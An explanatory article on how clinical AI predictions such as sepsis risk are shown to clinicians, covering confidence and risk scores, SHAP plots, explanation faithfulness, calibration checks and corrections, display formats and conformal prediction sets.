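# Explaining clinical AI predictions to clinicians: confidence scores, SHAP plots and heatmaps

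## What clinicians are shown and what it is meant to do

Clinical prediction tools are computer programs that use a patient's data, such as blood results, vital signs or scans, to estimate what condition the patient has or is likely to develop. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces such programs back to rule-based systems of the late 1950s. Newer tools are trained by machine learning on past patients' records, and what they learn is often too complex for even their developers to understand. Many developers therefore show two things alongside the prediction, a number for how likely or certain it is and a picture of the data that influenced it. The picture is usually called "explainable AI".

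### One patient and three displays

In an invented example, a patient on a general hospital ward has a blood lactate of 4.1 mmol/L, a respiratory rate of 28 breaths a minute and a systolic blood pressure of 118 mmHg. Lactate tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen. A model that predicts sepsis, which is organ damage caused by a faulty response to infection, estimates this patient's risk at 35%, compared with 8% for the average patient.

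The 35% is a risk score, the model's estimate of the probability that this patient has or will have the condition. Some screens instead show a confidence score, which is presented as how sure the model is of its answer and is usually the probability it gives to its top answer. The two scores differ little in a tool that chooses among several diagnoses. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) examines one such tool at a Danish online clinic, where the model divides its probability among depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. For a yes-or-no question such as sepsis, the scores can differ greatly. If the model gives sepsis 35%, its top answer is "no sepsis" and its confidence score is 65%. A doctor who sees "no sepsis, 65% confident" would probably act differently from one who sees "sepsis risk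 35%, average 8%", although both displays come from the same calculation. Either number is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 35 in 100 patients who score 35% have the condition.

The second kind of display is a plot of attributions, which are numbers or colours that show how much each input moved a prediction. For the example patient, the plot would start at 8% and show how the inputs brought the prediction to 35%, with a long upward bar for lactate, a shorter upward bar for respiratory rate, and a small downward bar for normal blood pressure. The attributions are usually SHAP values, which use a rule from game theory to divide the difference between the prediction and a baseline, here the average of 8%, among the inputs.

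A heatmap is the corresponding display for images. The sepsis model doesn't use images, but the same patient may have a chest X-ray, which a second model may analyse for pneumonia. The heatmap can then colour the part of the lung to which a separate calculation attributes the prediction.

### Where the displays came from

All of this came out of machine-learning research, which often used medicine as an example. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that varies the input around one case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. The paper's first figure shows a doctor reading a prediction of flu, with sneezing and headache counted for it and the absence of fatigue against it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all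 express an explanation as a base value plus one term for each input. They proved that only one way of setting the terms satisfies three conditions they considered desirable, and named the result SHAP.

The same group soon applied the idea to anaesthesia. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) used records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals to build Prescience, a system that predicts during an operation whether hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen, will occur in the next five minutes. Their sample display shows odds 2.4 times the usual and breaks that figure into factors that multiply: 1.9 for a high body mass index, 1.4 for a low tidal volume (shallow breaths), 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else. Five anaesthesiologists judged replayed recordings of surgery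 with and without the system. They did better with it, but it showed them the risk and the explanation together, so the study could not isolate the effect of the explanation. When the journal version came out, the University of Washington's Allen School (2018) reported in *"Prescience" interpretable machine-learning system for predicting complications during surgery* that the team still planned refinements before any use in operating rooms. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) find that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in their field, but that few of the prediction models have been adopted at the bedside.

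### The people in front of the screen

Ward doctors, nurses, surgeons and family doctors read these displays between other tasks, and most have no training in machine learning. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care. Eleven had worked with decision-support tools, none of them driven by AI, and the other three still charted observations on paper. Half of the 14 wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. One doctor said people use the tools that take the least effort. The interviews also suggested that junior staff may want the detail because they are still learning, while senior staff would look at it mainly when the output differs from what they expected.

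SHAP plots also need explaining. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart-failure clinicians a prototype screen with a percentage risk of acute deterioration and a SHAP plot of the laboratory values behind it. Eight of the 15 had never used AI at work. A cardiologist with 25 years of experience said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and seven of the 15 were at some point confused about what the plot or its values meant. A brief explanation resolved the confusion about axes and units, and twelve ranked the SHAP plot first among three formats. But the participants were volunteers recruited through professional networks, and they could ask an interviewer for help, which clinicians on a night shift cannot do.

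These readers also want a narrower kind of explanation than developers tend to assume. In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of hospital staff's views, a resident physician saw no need to know how the algorithm works, and participants in two of the reviewed studies cared about the output instead. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians in HIV care did want to know why the model had flagged a particular patient. These wishes are compatible, because a nurse can want to know why a patient was flagged without wanting to know how the program arrives at its numbers in general.

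### Four aims under one word

Papers on clinical AI often promise "interpretability" as though it were a single good. Lundberg and Lee, for instance, write that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust", which moves from comprehension to attitude in one step. It helps to keep four aims apart:

- understanding what the model did: the clinician can name the inputs that moved this prediction, and the direction in which each moved it;
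- trusting it: the clinician is willing to let the prediction count;
- relying on it appropriately: the clinician follows the AI when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong;
- deciding better for the patient: the right people get antibiotics sooner, and fewer others get them for nothing.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Kelly and colleagues distinguish trust based on reasoning a clinician recognises from trust based on tested performance. An attribution plot mainly supports trust based on reasoning, while a record of past results supports trust based on performance. Kelly and colleagues also endorse the view that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than simply try to maximise it.

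Now suppose that the example patient came in with an asthma attack and has had repeated doses of inhaled salbutamol. The drug can raise lactate on its own, the asthma accounts for the fast breathing, and the model has no input for either fact. The plot is correct in every bar. A nurse reads it and understands it. High lactate and rapid breathing are what the nurse learned to look for in sepsis, so trust goes up too. The team starts antibiotics and fluids that the patient does not need. The display has achieved the first two aims while reliance and the decision have both gone wrong. (One patient without sepsis cannot refute a figure of 35%, since about 65 in 100 such patients should turn out not to have it. The prediction is wrong here in the sense that anyone who knew about the salbutamol would put the risk lower.)

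The same plot could also have led to a better decision. A doctor who knows about the salbutamol can see that the prediction is based entirely on two values with another cause, and can discount it. Only a test on clinicians can show which outcome is more common on real wards.

A prediction might also improve care without anyone involved understanding the model, for example if staff see only "35%" but have a standing instruction to repeat the lactate and send a doctor within half an hour. A doctor may also rightly agree with an alert but change nothing, because they started treatment an hour earlier. Gambetti and colleagues describe a similar result for a tool that predicts a lethal heart rhythm. Clinicians said that such a tool could make them more confident in their actions, but the explanations did not change what they did, so a developer who measured only confidence would have reported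 a success.

Some recent work, such as *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, treats trust, reliance and performance as separate outcomes. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes reliance as appropriate when a clinician's confidence in the system matches its actual reliability. By that standard, neither dismissing every alert nor following every alert is appropriate.

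### Faithfulness, plausibility and false assurance

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model computed, and by its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what a clinician expects, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made this distinction for language software, and the distinction applies to medicine with little change.

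Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate program that learns from human-written justifications to write one for each prediction. Its justifications may be plausible, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model made the prediction. For example, a different sepsis model might reach 35% mainly because somebody ordered a lactate test at three in the morning, a sign that staff were already worried. The program might still write that high lactate and rapid breathing suggest sepsis. A ward doctor would probably accept this explanation, even though it misstates the main reason for the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who mistakes such an explanation of a reoffending score for the model's real reasoning, and they suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. The problem has become more pressing with language models that explain their own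 answers fluently. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on these explanations overemphasises plausibility, and notes that the field has no agreed measure of faithfulness.

The asthma case is the opposite, because the plot is faithful but the prediction is wrong. A faithful plot accurately shows how the model reached its prediction, even if the model is bad. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that distinguishes faithfulness, which concerns the model's decision process, from giving the correct argument for the task.

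An explanation that seems implausible to clinicians can be useful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss a data set in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would look accurate in testing but be worthless in practice. A faithful explanation would list the identification number among the reasons for a prediction, and any clinician would see at once that something was wrong. Developers who choose an explanation method by asking doctors which output seems most sensible therefore risk discarding the one that would expose the fault.

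Good practice is to check faithfulness and plausibility separately, as Lundberg and colleagues did for Prescience. As a check on faithfulness, they changed input values and compared the effect on the model's output with the attributions. They also reported that the explanations broadly agreed with the literature and with what anaesthesiologists already knew. This agreement supports plausibility but not faithfulness, because an unfaithful method could also produce explanations that match existing knowledge.

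Clinicians can judge an explanation by little more than its plausibility. Rahman and colleagues showed their interviewees one alert with two explanations, each produced by a different method. The top factor in one explanation matched the vital sign that had triggered the alert, but none of the factors in the other did. The interviewees were not much concerned by this, provided the alert was accurate. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen cases in which it was accurate, and clinicians responding to an alert at the bedside do not yet know whether it is.

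A display gives false assurance when it raises a clinician's confidence in a prediction without giving evidence that the prediction is right. This differs from over-reliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, because a clinician can be falsely assured about a prediction that happens to be correct. In interviews by Haas and colleagues, nine of the 15 clinicians responded favourably about the SHAP plot when asked what each explanation conveyed about the prediction's reliability or accuracy. This suggests that false assurance can arise easily, since a SHAP plot holds no information about how often the model is right. The model behind this plot was trained on a data set of 173 observations, and its makers call it inadequate for clinical use.

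A sensible-looking explanation can be evidence that a prediction is right, but its strength depends on how much more often sensible explanations accompany right predictions than wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's alerts are right 80% of the time, and that the plot looks sensible for 90% of the right alerts and 80% of the wrong ones. A sensible plot should then raise a clinician's confidence from 80% to about 82%, while an absurd plot should lower it to about 67%. With figures like these, the plot is far more useful as a warning than as reassurance, and a clinician who feels nearly certain after seeing a sensible plot is overconfident.

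## Checking the probability before it is shown

A predicted risk of 35% is useful only if the model is well calibrated, so someone has to compare its predicted risks with what happened to past patients before clinicians see the number. The comparison often shows a consistent error that a simple correction can fix.

### Why the raw output is not yet a probability

A model's output usually runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, so it looks like a probability even when it only ranks patients. The health-records company Epic supplies a sepsis model to hundreds of US hospitals, and the model's second version gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) state in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) also note in *Patient Versus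 Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the score is not an absolute probability.

The same score can even mean different things at different hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) looked for the score at which the Epic model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each of four US health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. Each system had tuned the model to its own past patients, so a nurse who moved from one to the other would have to relearn what a score of 20 means.

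Other models do output probabilities, but training can distort them. Training adjusts a neural network to reduce a penalty, which is larger when the network gives the right answer a lower probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that a network which already classifies nearly every training case correctly can still reduce the penalty by pushing its probabilities towards 100%. Those probabilities are then too high on new cases. In one of their image-recognition networks, the probabilities got worse while the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27%.

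When a condition is rare, developers often give the few positive cases extra weight in training so that the model does not miss them, which tends to make the predicted risks too high. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear*, a study of leg pain in children, gives this weighting as the reason its highest predicted risks were still too high after a correction.

### Three quantities that screens confuse

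The model estimates the example patient's risk of sepsis at 35%, so the probability of its top answer, "no sepsis", is 65%. Neither figure shows how uncertain the estimate is. That uncertainty depends largely on how much data the developers had on patients like this one.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, show how uncertain a single patient's predicted risk can be. They built a model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack twice, once on 40,830 patients and once on a random 500 of them. To see how much a patient's prediction varied, they used bootstrapping, rebuilding the model 10,000 times, each time on a new data set of the same size drawn at random from the original, with repeats allowed. For one patient, the model built on 500 people gave a risk of 24%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 8% to 58%.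 A screen with a confidence score would show that patient as "survives, 76% confident", without the interval.

A risk near 50% can still be a firm estimate. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization* describes people with a 44% probability of allergic sensitisation, and attributes the figure to a real mixture of sensitised and non-sensitised people with the same blood results. More data would leave it near 44%. For another combination of blood results, the model's training data included only 36 people, so more data could change that estimate considerably.

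Missing data also make an estimate less reliable. Epic advises hospitals to discard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary so much. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, which excluded 30% of the encounters with sepsis at the University of Michigan. If a screen showed one of these early scores, it would look as reliable as any other.

A bootstrap interval reflects only the chance involved in which patients entered the data set. Riley and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable where the data do not represent the place of use. A narrow interval from one hospital can therefore surround the wrong probability in another. Predictions also depend on the choice of algorithm. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports that models for deep vein thrombosis performed similarly overall, but their predictions for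 individuals varied widely. Some neural networks produce an uncertainty score for each patient, but *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* cautions that the common methods do not guarantee that this score reflects the evidence behind the case.

### Comparing stated risk with what happened

A hospital can check calibration only across groups of patients, because a single patient either has sepsis or does not. It can run the model with the scores hidden from staff and wait for the outcomes, then group the patients by predicted risk and count how many in each group had sepsis. The table gives invented results for 2,950 patients. Its last column shows a correction, explained below.

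| Stated risk | Patients | With sepsis | Observed rate | Risk after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2% | 1,700 | 18 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| about 10% | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| about 35% | 200 | 44 | 22% | 22% |
| about 60% | 50 | 21 | 42% | 44% |

The example patient belongs in the third row. Of 200 patients with a stated risk of about 35%, 44 (22%) had sepsis. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since 44 cases in 200 are consistent with a true rate of roughly 17% to 28%.

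A calibration curve plots the same comparison, with stated risk along the bottom and the observed rate up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. These four points all lie below it, so the model overestimates risk. Four groups make a crude curve, and analysts usually prefer a smooth one with a band for uncertainty. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it. The invented data include only 140 patients with sepsis, so the curve would be imprecise, especially at the top, where it is based on 50 people.

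For small data sets, Van Calster and colleagues accept two summary numbers instead. The calibration intercept measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. Its target is 0, and a negative value means overestimation. The calibration slope measures the spread of the predicted risks. Its target is 1, and a value below 1 means that high risks are too high and low risks are too low.

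The measure that papers report most often, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), does not show whether predicted risks are too high or too low. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, so it depends only on ranking, and halving every risk would leave it unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients, with almost equal AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At a treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. The other, which had the slightly higher AUROC, overestimated risk and would select 206. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, studies of machine-learning models leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure.

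### The Brier score and expected calibration error

Two formulas compress the comparison into one number. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a patient with the condition and 0 for a patient without it:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and the true probabilities give the lowest expected score. But most of the score comes from uncertainty in the outcomes, which no model can remove. For the 200 patients above, a stated risk of 35% gives a score of 0.189, and the correct 22% gives 0.172. An error of 13 percentage points, enough to change treatment, raises the score by less than 0.02.

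The Brier score also depends on how common the condition is. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that perfect predictions can score close to 0.25 when about half the patients have the condition, and that chance can raise the score in small samples. When a condition is rare, a model can get a low score, which looks good, even if it does little better than predicting the average risk for everyone. *Risk factors for invasive fungal infections after kidney transplantation* tested a model on 223 patients from outside its development data, 27 of whom had an infection. It reports a calibration intercept of −0.43, a slope of 0.81 and a Brier score of 0.102, and interprets the Brier score as a sign of relatively low prediction error. Predicting the overall infection rate of 12% for every patient would have scored about 0.106, which is only slightly worse.

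Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap more directly. It averages the distance between observed rate and stated risk over the groups, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (patients in group / all patients) × |observed rate − average stated risk|

The ECE for the four groups in the table is 0.032, or about 3 percentage points. Predictions are off by 13 points for the patients at 35% and by 18 for those at 60%, but these patients are few, and the 1,700 low-risk patients outweigh them in the average. The ECE also changes with the choice of groups, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a group. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average rate would have an ECE of zero but couldn't tell patients apart.

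Neural network researchers, including Guo and colleagues, usually calculate ECE for the model's top answer instead of the risk. For the same 200 patients, the top answer is "no sepsis" with 65% confidence, and it is right for 156 of them, or 78%. By that measure the model is underconfident, although it overestimates the risk of sepsis. Readers of a calibration figure need to know whether it describes the top answer or the risk.

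*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and recommends that developers always report the calibration plot itself. It makes the same recommendation for the AUROC, a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones.

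### Correcting the number

The simplest correction shifts every prediction by the same amount in log-odds. A probability of 35% has log-odds of ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62, and 22% has log-odds of ln(0.22/0.78) = −1.27, so the shift is about −0.65. One group alone would not justify applying this shift to every prediction, but it also brings the other three groups in the table close to their observed rates.

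The correction doesn't change how patients are ranked, but it can change which patients trigger an alert. If the hospital alerts at 30%, the example patient now falls below the threshold. The hospital then has to decide whether 30% is the right threshold, since it may have seemed right only because the probabilities were inflated.

Guo and colleagues recommend a different correction for neural networks, called temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the network turns them into probabilities. The developer chooses the T that makes the probabilities fit best on cases held back from training. A T above 1 pulls every prediction towards even odds without changing the top answer. In their tests, temperature scaling cut the ECE of one image-recognition network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

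Temperature scaling, which divides a yes-or-no model's log-odds by a number T, would be the wrong tool for the sepsis model. A T of 2 would raise the patient's 35% to 42%. A T of 0.49 would lower 35% to 22%, but it would also raise predictions of 60% to 70%, when only 42% of those patients had sepsis. Platt scaling can make both corrections because it multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another.

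### Why the SHAP plot looks the same either way

A SHAP value is calculated from differences between the model's outputs with an input known and with it unknown, so a correction that adds the same constant to every output doesn't change the SHAP values. Suppose the plot is in log-odds and starts at −2.44, or 8%. Before the correction, the bars for lactate, respiratory rate and blood pressure add up to +1.82, so the plot ends at −0.62, or 35%. The correction lowers the start to −3.09 and the end to −1.27, or 22%, without changing the length of any bar.

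A clinician therefore cannot tell from the bars that the score is too high, because they are the same whether the model is right or 13 points out. Temperature scaling would change the bars, but it would divide them all by the same number, so their order and proportions would stay the same. In percentage points, their total would shrink from 27 to about 18, but a clinician sees only one of the two plots and has nothing to compare it with. If a developer corrects the score but not the plot's starting point, the screen will show a risk of 22% and, below it, a plot that ends at 35%.

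Calibration can still affect the quality of an explanation. Methods such as SHAP feed the model altered inputs, and *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) shows that unreliable probabilities on those inputs make the attributions worse. Errors that vary from one altered input to the next distort the bars, while a constant shift does not because it is the same for every input. The finished plot does not show these varying errors either.

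### Recalibration at a new hospital

A correction holds only for patients like those used to estimate it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed. Hospitals differ in how common a condition is, which patients they admit, how often they take measurements and how they record them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies tested their model on data from elsewhere.

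The direction of the error is hard to guess. A model developed where a condition is common tends to overestimate risk where it is rarer. But Van Calster and colleagues describe a coronary artery disease model developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% of patients had it, and the model still overestimated risk, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. A shift of −1.04 in log-odds would lower a predicted risk of 35% to 16%.

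A new hospital can therefore begin with a silent run, as in the table. If the predicted risks are too high or too low throughout, shifting them all may be enough. If the slope is also wrong, the hospital can adjust their spread too. With enough data, it can re-estimate the whole model, which is what improved calibration in Innsbruck. It should test any correction on later patients, because the correction will look good on the patients whose data were used to make it. Patients and practice also change, so the hospital needs to repeat the check after launch.

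Dutta and colleagues' test of Epic's sepsis model shows that a locally trained model still needs this check. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, trained the model on about 250,000 of its own earlier encounters, then ran it silently on 198,494 new ones in 2024. Under the definition of sepsis used in training, which 2.9% of encounters met, the AUROC was 0.89 and the ECE was 0.05. An ECE of five percentage points is larger than the rate of sepsis itself. Underestimates could account for at most 2.9 of those points, so at least part of the gap must come from overestimation. Under a second definition, which 1.2% of encounters met, the ECE was 0.07.

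Dutta and colleagues call the score's calibration relatively poor, and at every threshold, at most half of the flagged patients had sepsis. Some of the poor calibration comes from treating the 0–100 score as a percentage, and some may come from judging each encounter by the highest of its many scores. But a clinician who sees a high score on a scale of 100 is likely to read it as a percentage too.

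### Errors that cancel between groups

Even a perfect calibration curve shows only that stated risks are right on average. For example, the same 200 patients, now with a corrected risk of 22%, might include 60 who had had repeated salbutamol, like the asthma patient described earlier. If 3 of these 60 had sepsis and the other 41 cases were among the remaining 140 patients, the observed rates would be 5% with repeated salbutamol and 29% without. The curve would still pass exactly through 22%, but the corrected score would be more than four times too high for the salbutamol patients.

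Real data suggest the same. Tuttle and colleagues ran Epic's model in three Massachusetts hospitals without local tuning and counted scores of 25 or more as alerts. Of the alerted patients under 34, 22.9% had sepsis, compared with 13.7% of those over 69, although sepsis was ten times as common in the older group overall. This is weaker evidence than a calibration curve for each age group would be, because an alert covers every score from 25 up and only about 19 of the younger patients had both an alert and sepsis.

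The usual obstacle is having too few patients in each group. Riley and colleagues recommend separate curves for groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, but point out that each curve is then based on fewer patients and has a wider band of uncertainty. A hospital also cannot draw a curve for a group it has not recorded. If nobody entered the salbutamol in a form that the analysts can use, the 60 patients who had it are averaged in with everyone else, and only the doctor or nurse at the bedside can know that the score does not fit them.

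## Choosing how to show risk and confidence

Even if the hospital has checked the sepsis model and trusts its 35% estimate for the example patient, the designer still has to choose what staff will see. The table shows eight options for this patient. The cut-off, interval and list of diagnoses are invented.

| Format | What staff would see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | Sepsis risk 35% |
| Natural frequency | About 35 of 100 patients with this score have sepsis |
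| Comparison with the average | Sepsis risk 35%, average ward patient 8% |
| Risk band | Red (30% or more) |
| Verbal label | High risk of sepsis |
| Interval | Sepsis risk 35% (24% to 48%) |
| Set of diagnoses | Asthma attack or sepsis |
| Withheld answer | No score: blood count missing |

### Percentages, frequencies and averages

A percentage takes little space, and a hospital can set any alert threshold on it. But a nurse who sees only "35%" may not know what it is a percentage of and could mistake it for the severity of the illness or for a sign that the model is unsure.

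A natural frequency specifies which group the risk refers to and makes the 65 patients without sepsis harder to forget. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people often reason badly with probabilities, for instance by ignoring how common something is. But "35 of 100 patients like this" suggests that the patients share a history, when they share only a score. A doctor who knows that this patient has had repeated salbutamol can compare the patient with others who have the same score and have also had the drug repeatedly, a group with a lower risk.

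The frequency can also be a real count from the hospital's records. In the silent run described earlier, the screen would have shown "44 of the last 200 patients with a score near 35% had sepsis", and anyone reading it could have spotted the overestimate. But frequencies take longer to read, and they need a fixed denominator because "8 of 100" and "3 of 1,000" are hard to compare at a glance.

A comparison with the average patient helps because 35% can look low to someone who thinks of 50% as the dividing line, but it is clearly unusual next to an average of 8%. The SHAP plot starts from the same 8%, so the comparison will match the plot. Showing both percentages is safer than showing a ratio. The example patient has 4.4 times the average risk but 6.2 times the average odds, and a reader who mistook the odds ratio for a risk ratio would put the risk at 50%. A ratio can also make a tiny risk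 look alarming, since 0.4% is four times 0.1%.

### Bands, labels and intervals

With coloured risk bands, staff can scan a ward list for red faster than they could compare 30 percentages. Bands work well when each colour has its own response, such as a doctor's visit within half an hour. However, they hide detail. With a cut-off at 30%, a patient at 31% looks the same as one at 90% but different from one at 29%.

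*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives some evidence against replacing numbers with categories. The experiment measured participants' own calibration error, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities they stated and how often those probabilities came true. Among people who saw the AI's original probabilities, this error fell from 0.063 in the first phase to 0.041 in the third, roughly a drop from 25 to 20 percentage points in the typical gap. Among people who saw categories, it stayed at 0.067. Recalibrated probabilities did not help either, with the error going from 0.062 to 0.068. This suggests that showing a better number won't automatically improve the reader's own judgement, but clinical scores still need correcting because inflated risks would lead clinicians to treat the wrong patients.

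Verbal labels are easy to read but vague. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, point out that one earlier study counted 75% as high confidence and another as medium. They chose labels anyway and tested what happens when the labels are wrong. Their 184 participants, from the general public, answered 20 logic puzzles alone and then saw a simulated AI's advice, marked as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right for half the puzzles.

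Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched the advice (high for right, low for wrong), but by only 2 when the labels were reversed. Participants often followed wrong advice that had a high label. Those who had started with a wrong answer rejected right advice with a low label far more often than they accepted it.

An interval can show that an estimate rests on little data, but it may not help a clinician decide. Riley and colleagues' small model gave the heart attack patient an estimate of 24%, with an interval from 8% to 58%. Even a narrower interval, from 24% to 48%, includes risks above and below the threshold if the hospital acts at 30%. Readers may also assume that the interval covers every source of error, but the salbutamol could put the example patient's true risk well below 24% without widening the interval. A short note such as "few similar patients in the data",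 shown only when the interval is wide, may be more useful on a ward.

### Sets of diagnoses and conformal prediction

A tool that chooses among several diagnoses can show a short list instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction builds such lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the right diagnosis at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%.

Suppose that a second invented model considers four explanations for the example patient's condition. It gives an asthma attack 48%, sepsis 35%, a blood clot in the lung 12% and heart failure 5%. The developer builds the set as follows:

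1. Set aside some patients, here 99, whose diagnosis is known and whose records played no part in training.
2. For each of them, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. The result is a misfit score, which is high when the model gave the truth little chance.
3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, rounding up if the position is not a whole number. Suppose that this score is 0.80.
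4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a misfit score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 20%. The example patient's set is "asthma attack or sepsis".

This works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their misfit score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

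But the 90% is an average. With only 99 patients set aside, the long-run rate for one hospital's sets could be from about 83% to 95%. The rate could also be much lower for a group such as patients on salbutamol, if it was higher for everyone else. The 90% does not carry over to a hospital with different patients.

Sets work poorly for yes-or-no questions. If the sepsis model used the same 20% cut-off, both "sepsis" at 35% and "no sepsis" at 65% would pass, and the clinician would see "sepsis or no sepsis", which is less informative than the risk score. Worse, sets can miss rare conditions. If 8% of patients have sepsis, a tool that showed "no sepsis" for everyone would be right 92% of the time, so it would meet the 90% target while missing every case. A developer can avoid this by calculating a separate cut-off from patients who had sepsis, so that the set includes sepsis for at least 90%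 of them. Sets make more sense for a tool that chooses among several disorders, such as the Danish mental health model.

### An experiment with 28 clinicians

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested confidence scores on 28 US clinicians who work in breast cancer care, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, in rounds of ten. They worked without AI in the first round and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. The third round added the probability of each diagnosis, the fourth marked the suspected tumour, and the fifth marked areas of high and low confidence. The AI was correct about 81% of the time. Clinicians rated how much they trusted and agreed with each suggestion on five-point scales, and gave their own diagnosis if they disagreed.

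The analysis counts a top probability of 90% or more as high confidence and anything lower as low confidence. It compares both with the round in which clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis without a score. In the table, p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

| Outcome | No score | Change with a low score | Change with a high score |
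|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.031 | −0.163 (p = 0.023) | +0.103 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement | 3.224 | −0.186 (p = 0.005) | +0.108 (p = 0.121) |
| Decision time | 0.260 | +0.131 (p = 0.009) | −0.012 (p = 0.818) |
| Accuracy | 0.738 | −0.087 (p = 0.675) | −0.015 (p = 0.020) |

Low scores were associated with less trust, less agreement and slower decisions. According to the abstract, high scores also "substantially increased trust", but the table shows a rise of only about a tenth of a point, which was not significant.

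According to the abstract, high scores also led to over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. The reported drop is only 1.5 percentage points, and the accuracy row probably contains a mistake, because it lists this drop as significant and an 8.7-point drop with low scores as insignificant. For both to be true, the estimate for high scores would have to be about 32 times as precise as the one for low scores, which would take roughly 1,000 times as many images. Together, the clinicians saw only 840 images with scores. Swapping either the two p-values or the two coefficients would make the estimates almost equally precise. If the p-values were swapped, the significant drop was with low scores, which removes the evidence for over-reliance. If the coefficients were swapped, high scores reduced accuracy by 8.7 points, and over-reliance was much worse than reported.

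Even the clear results have other possible explanations. Low scores appear on images that are hard for the AI, and clinicians might have hesitated over those images even without a score. Everyone also did the rounds in the same order, so the effect of the scores can't be separated from practice and fatigue. Two of the three rounds with scores also marked the tumour, which may have affected the results too.

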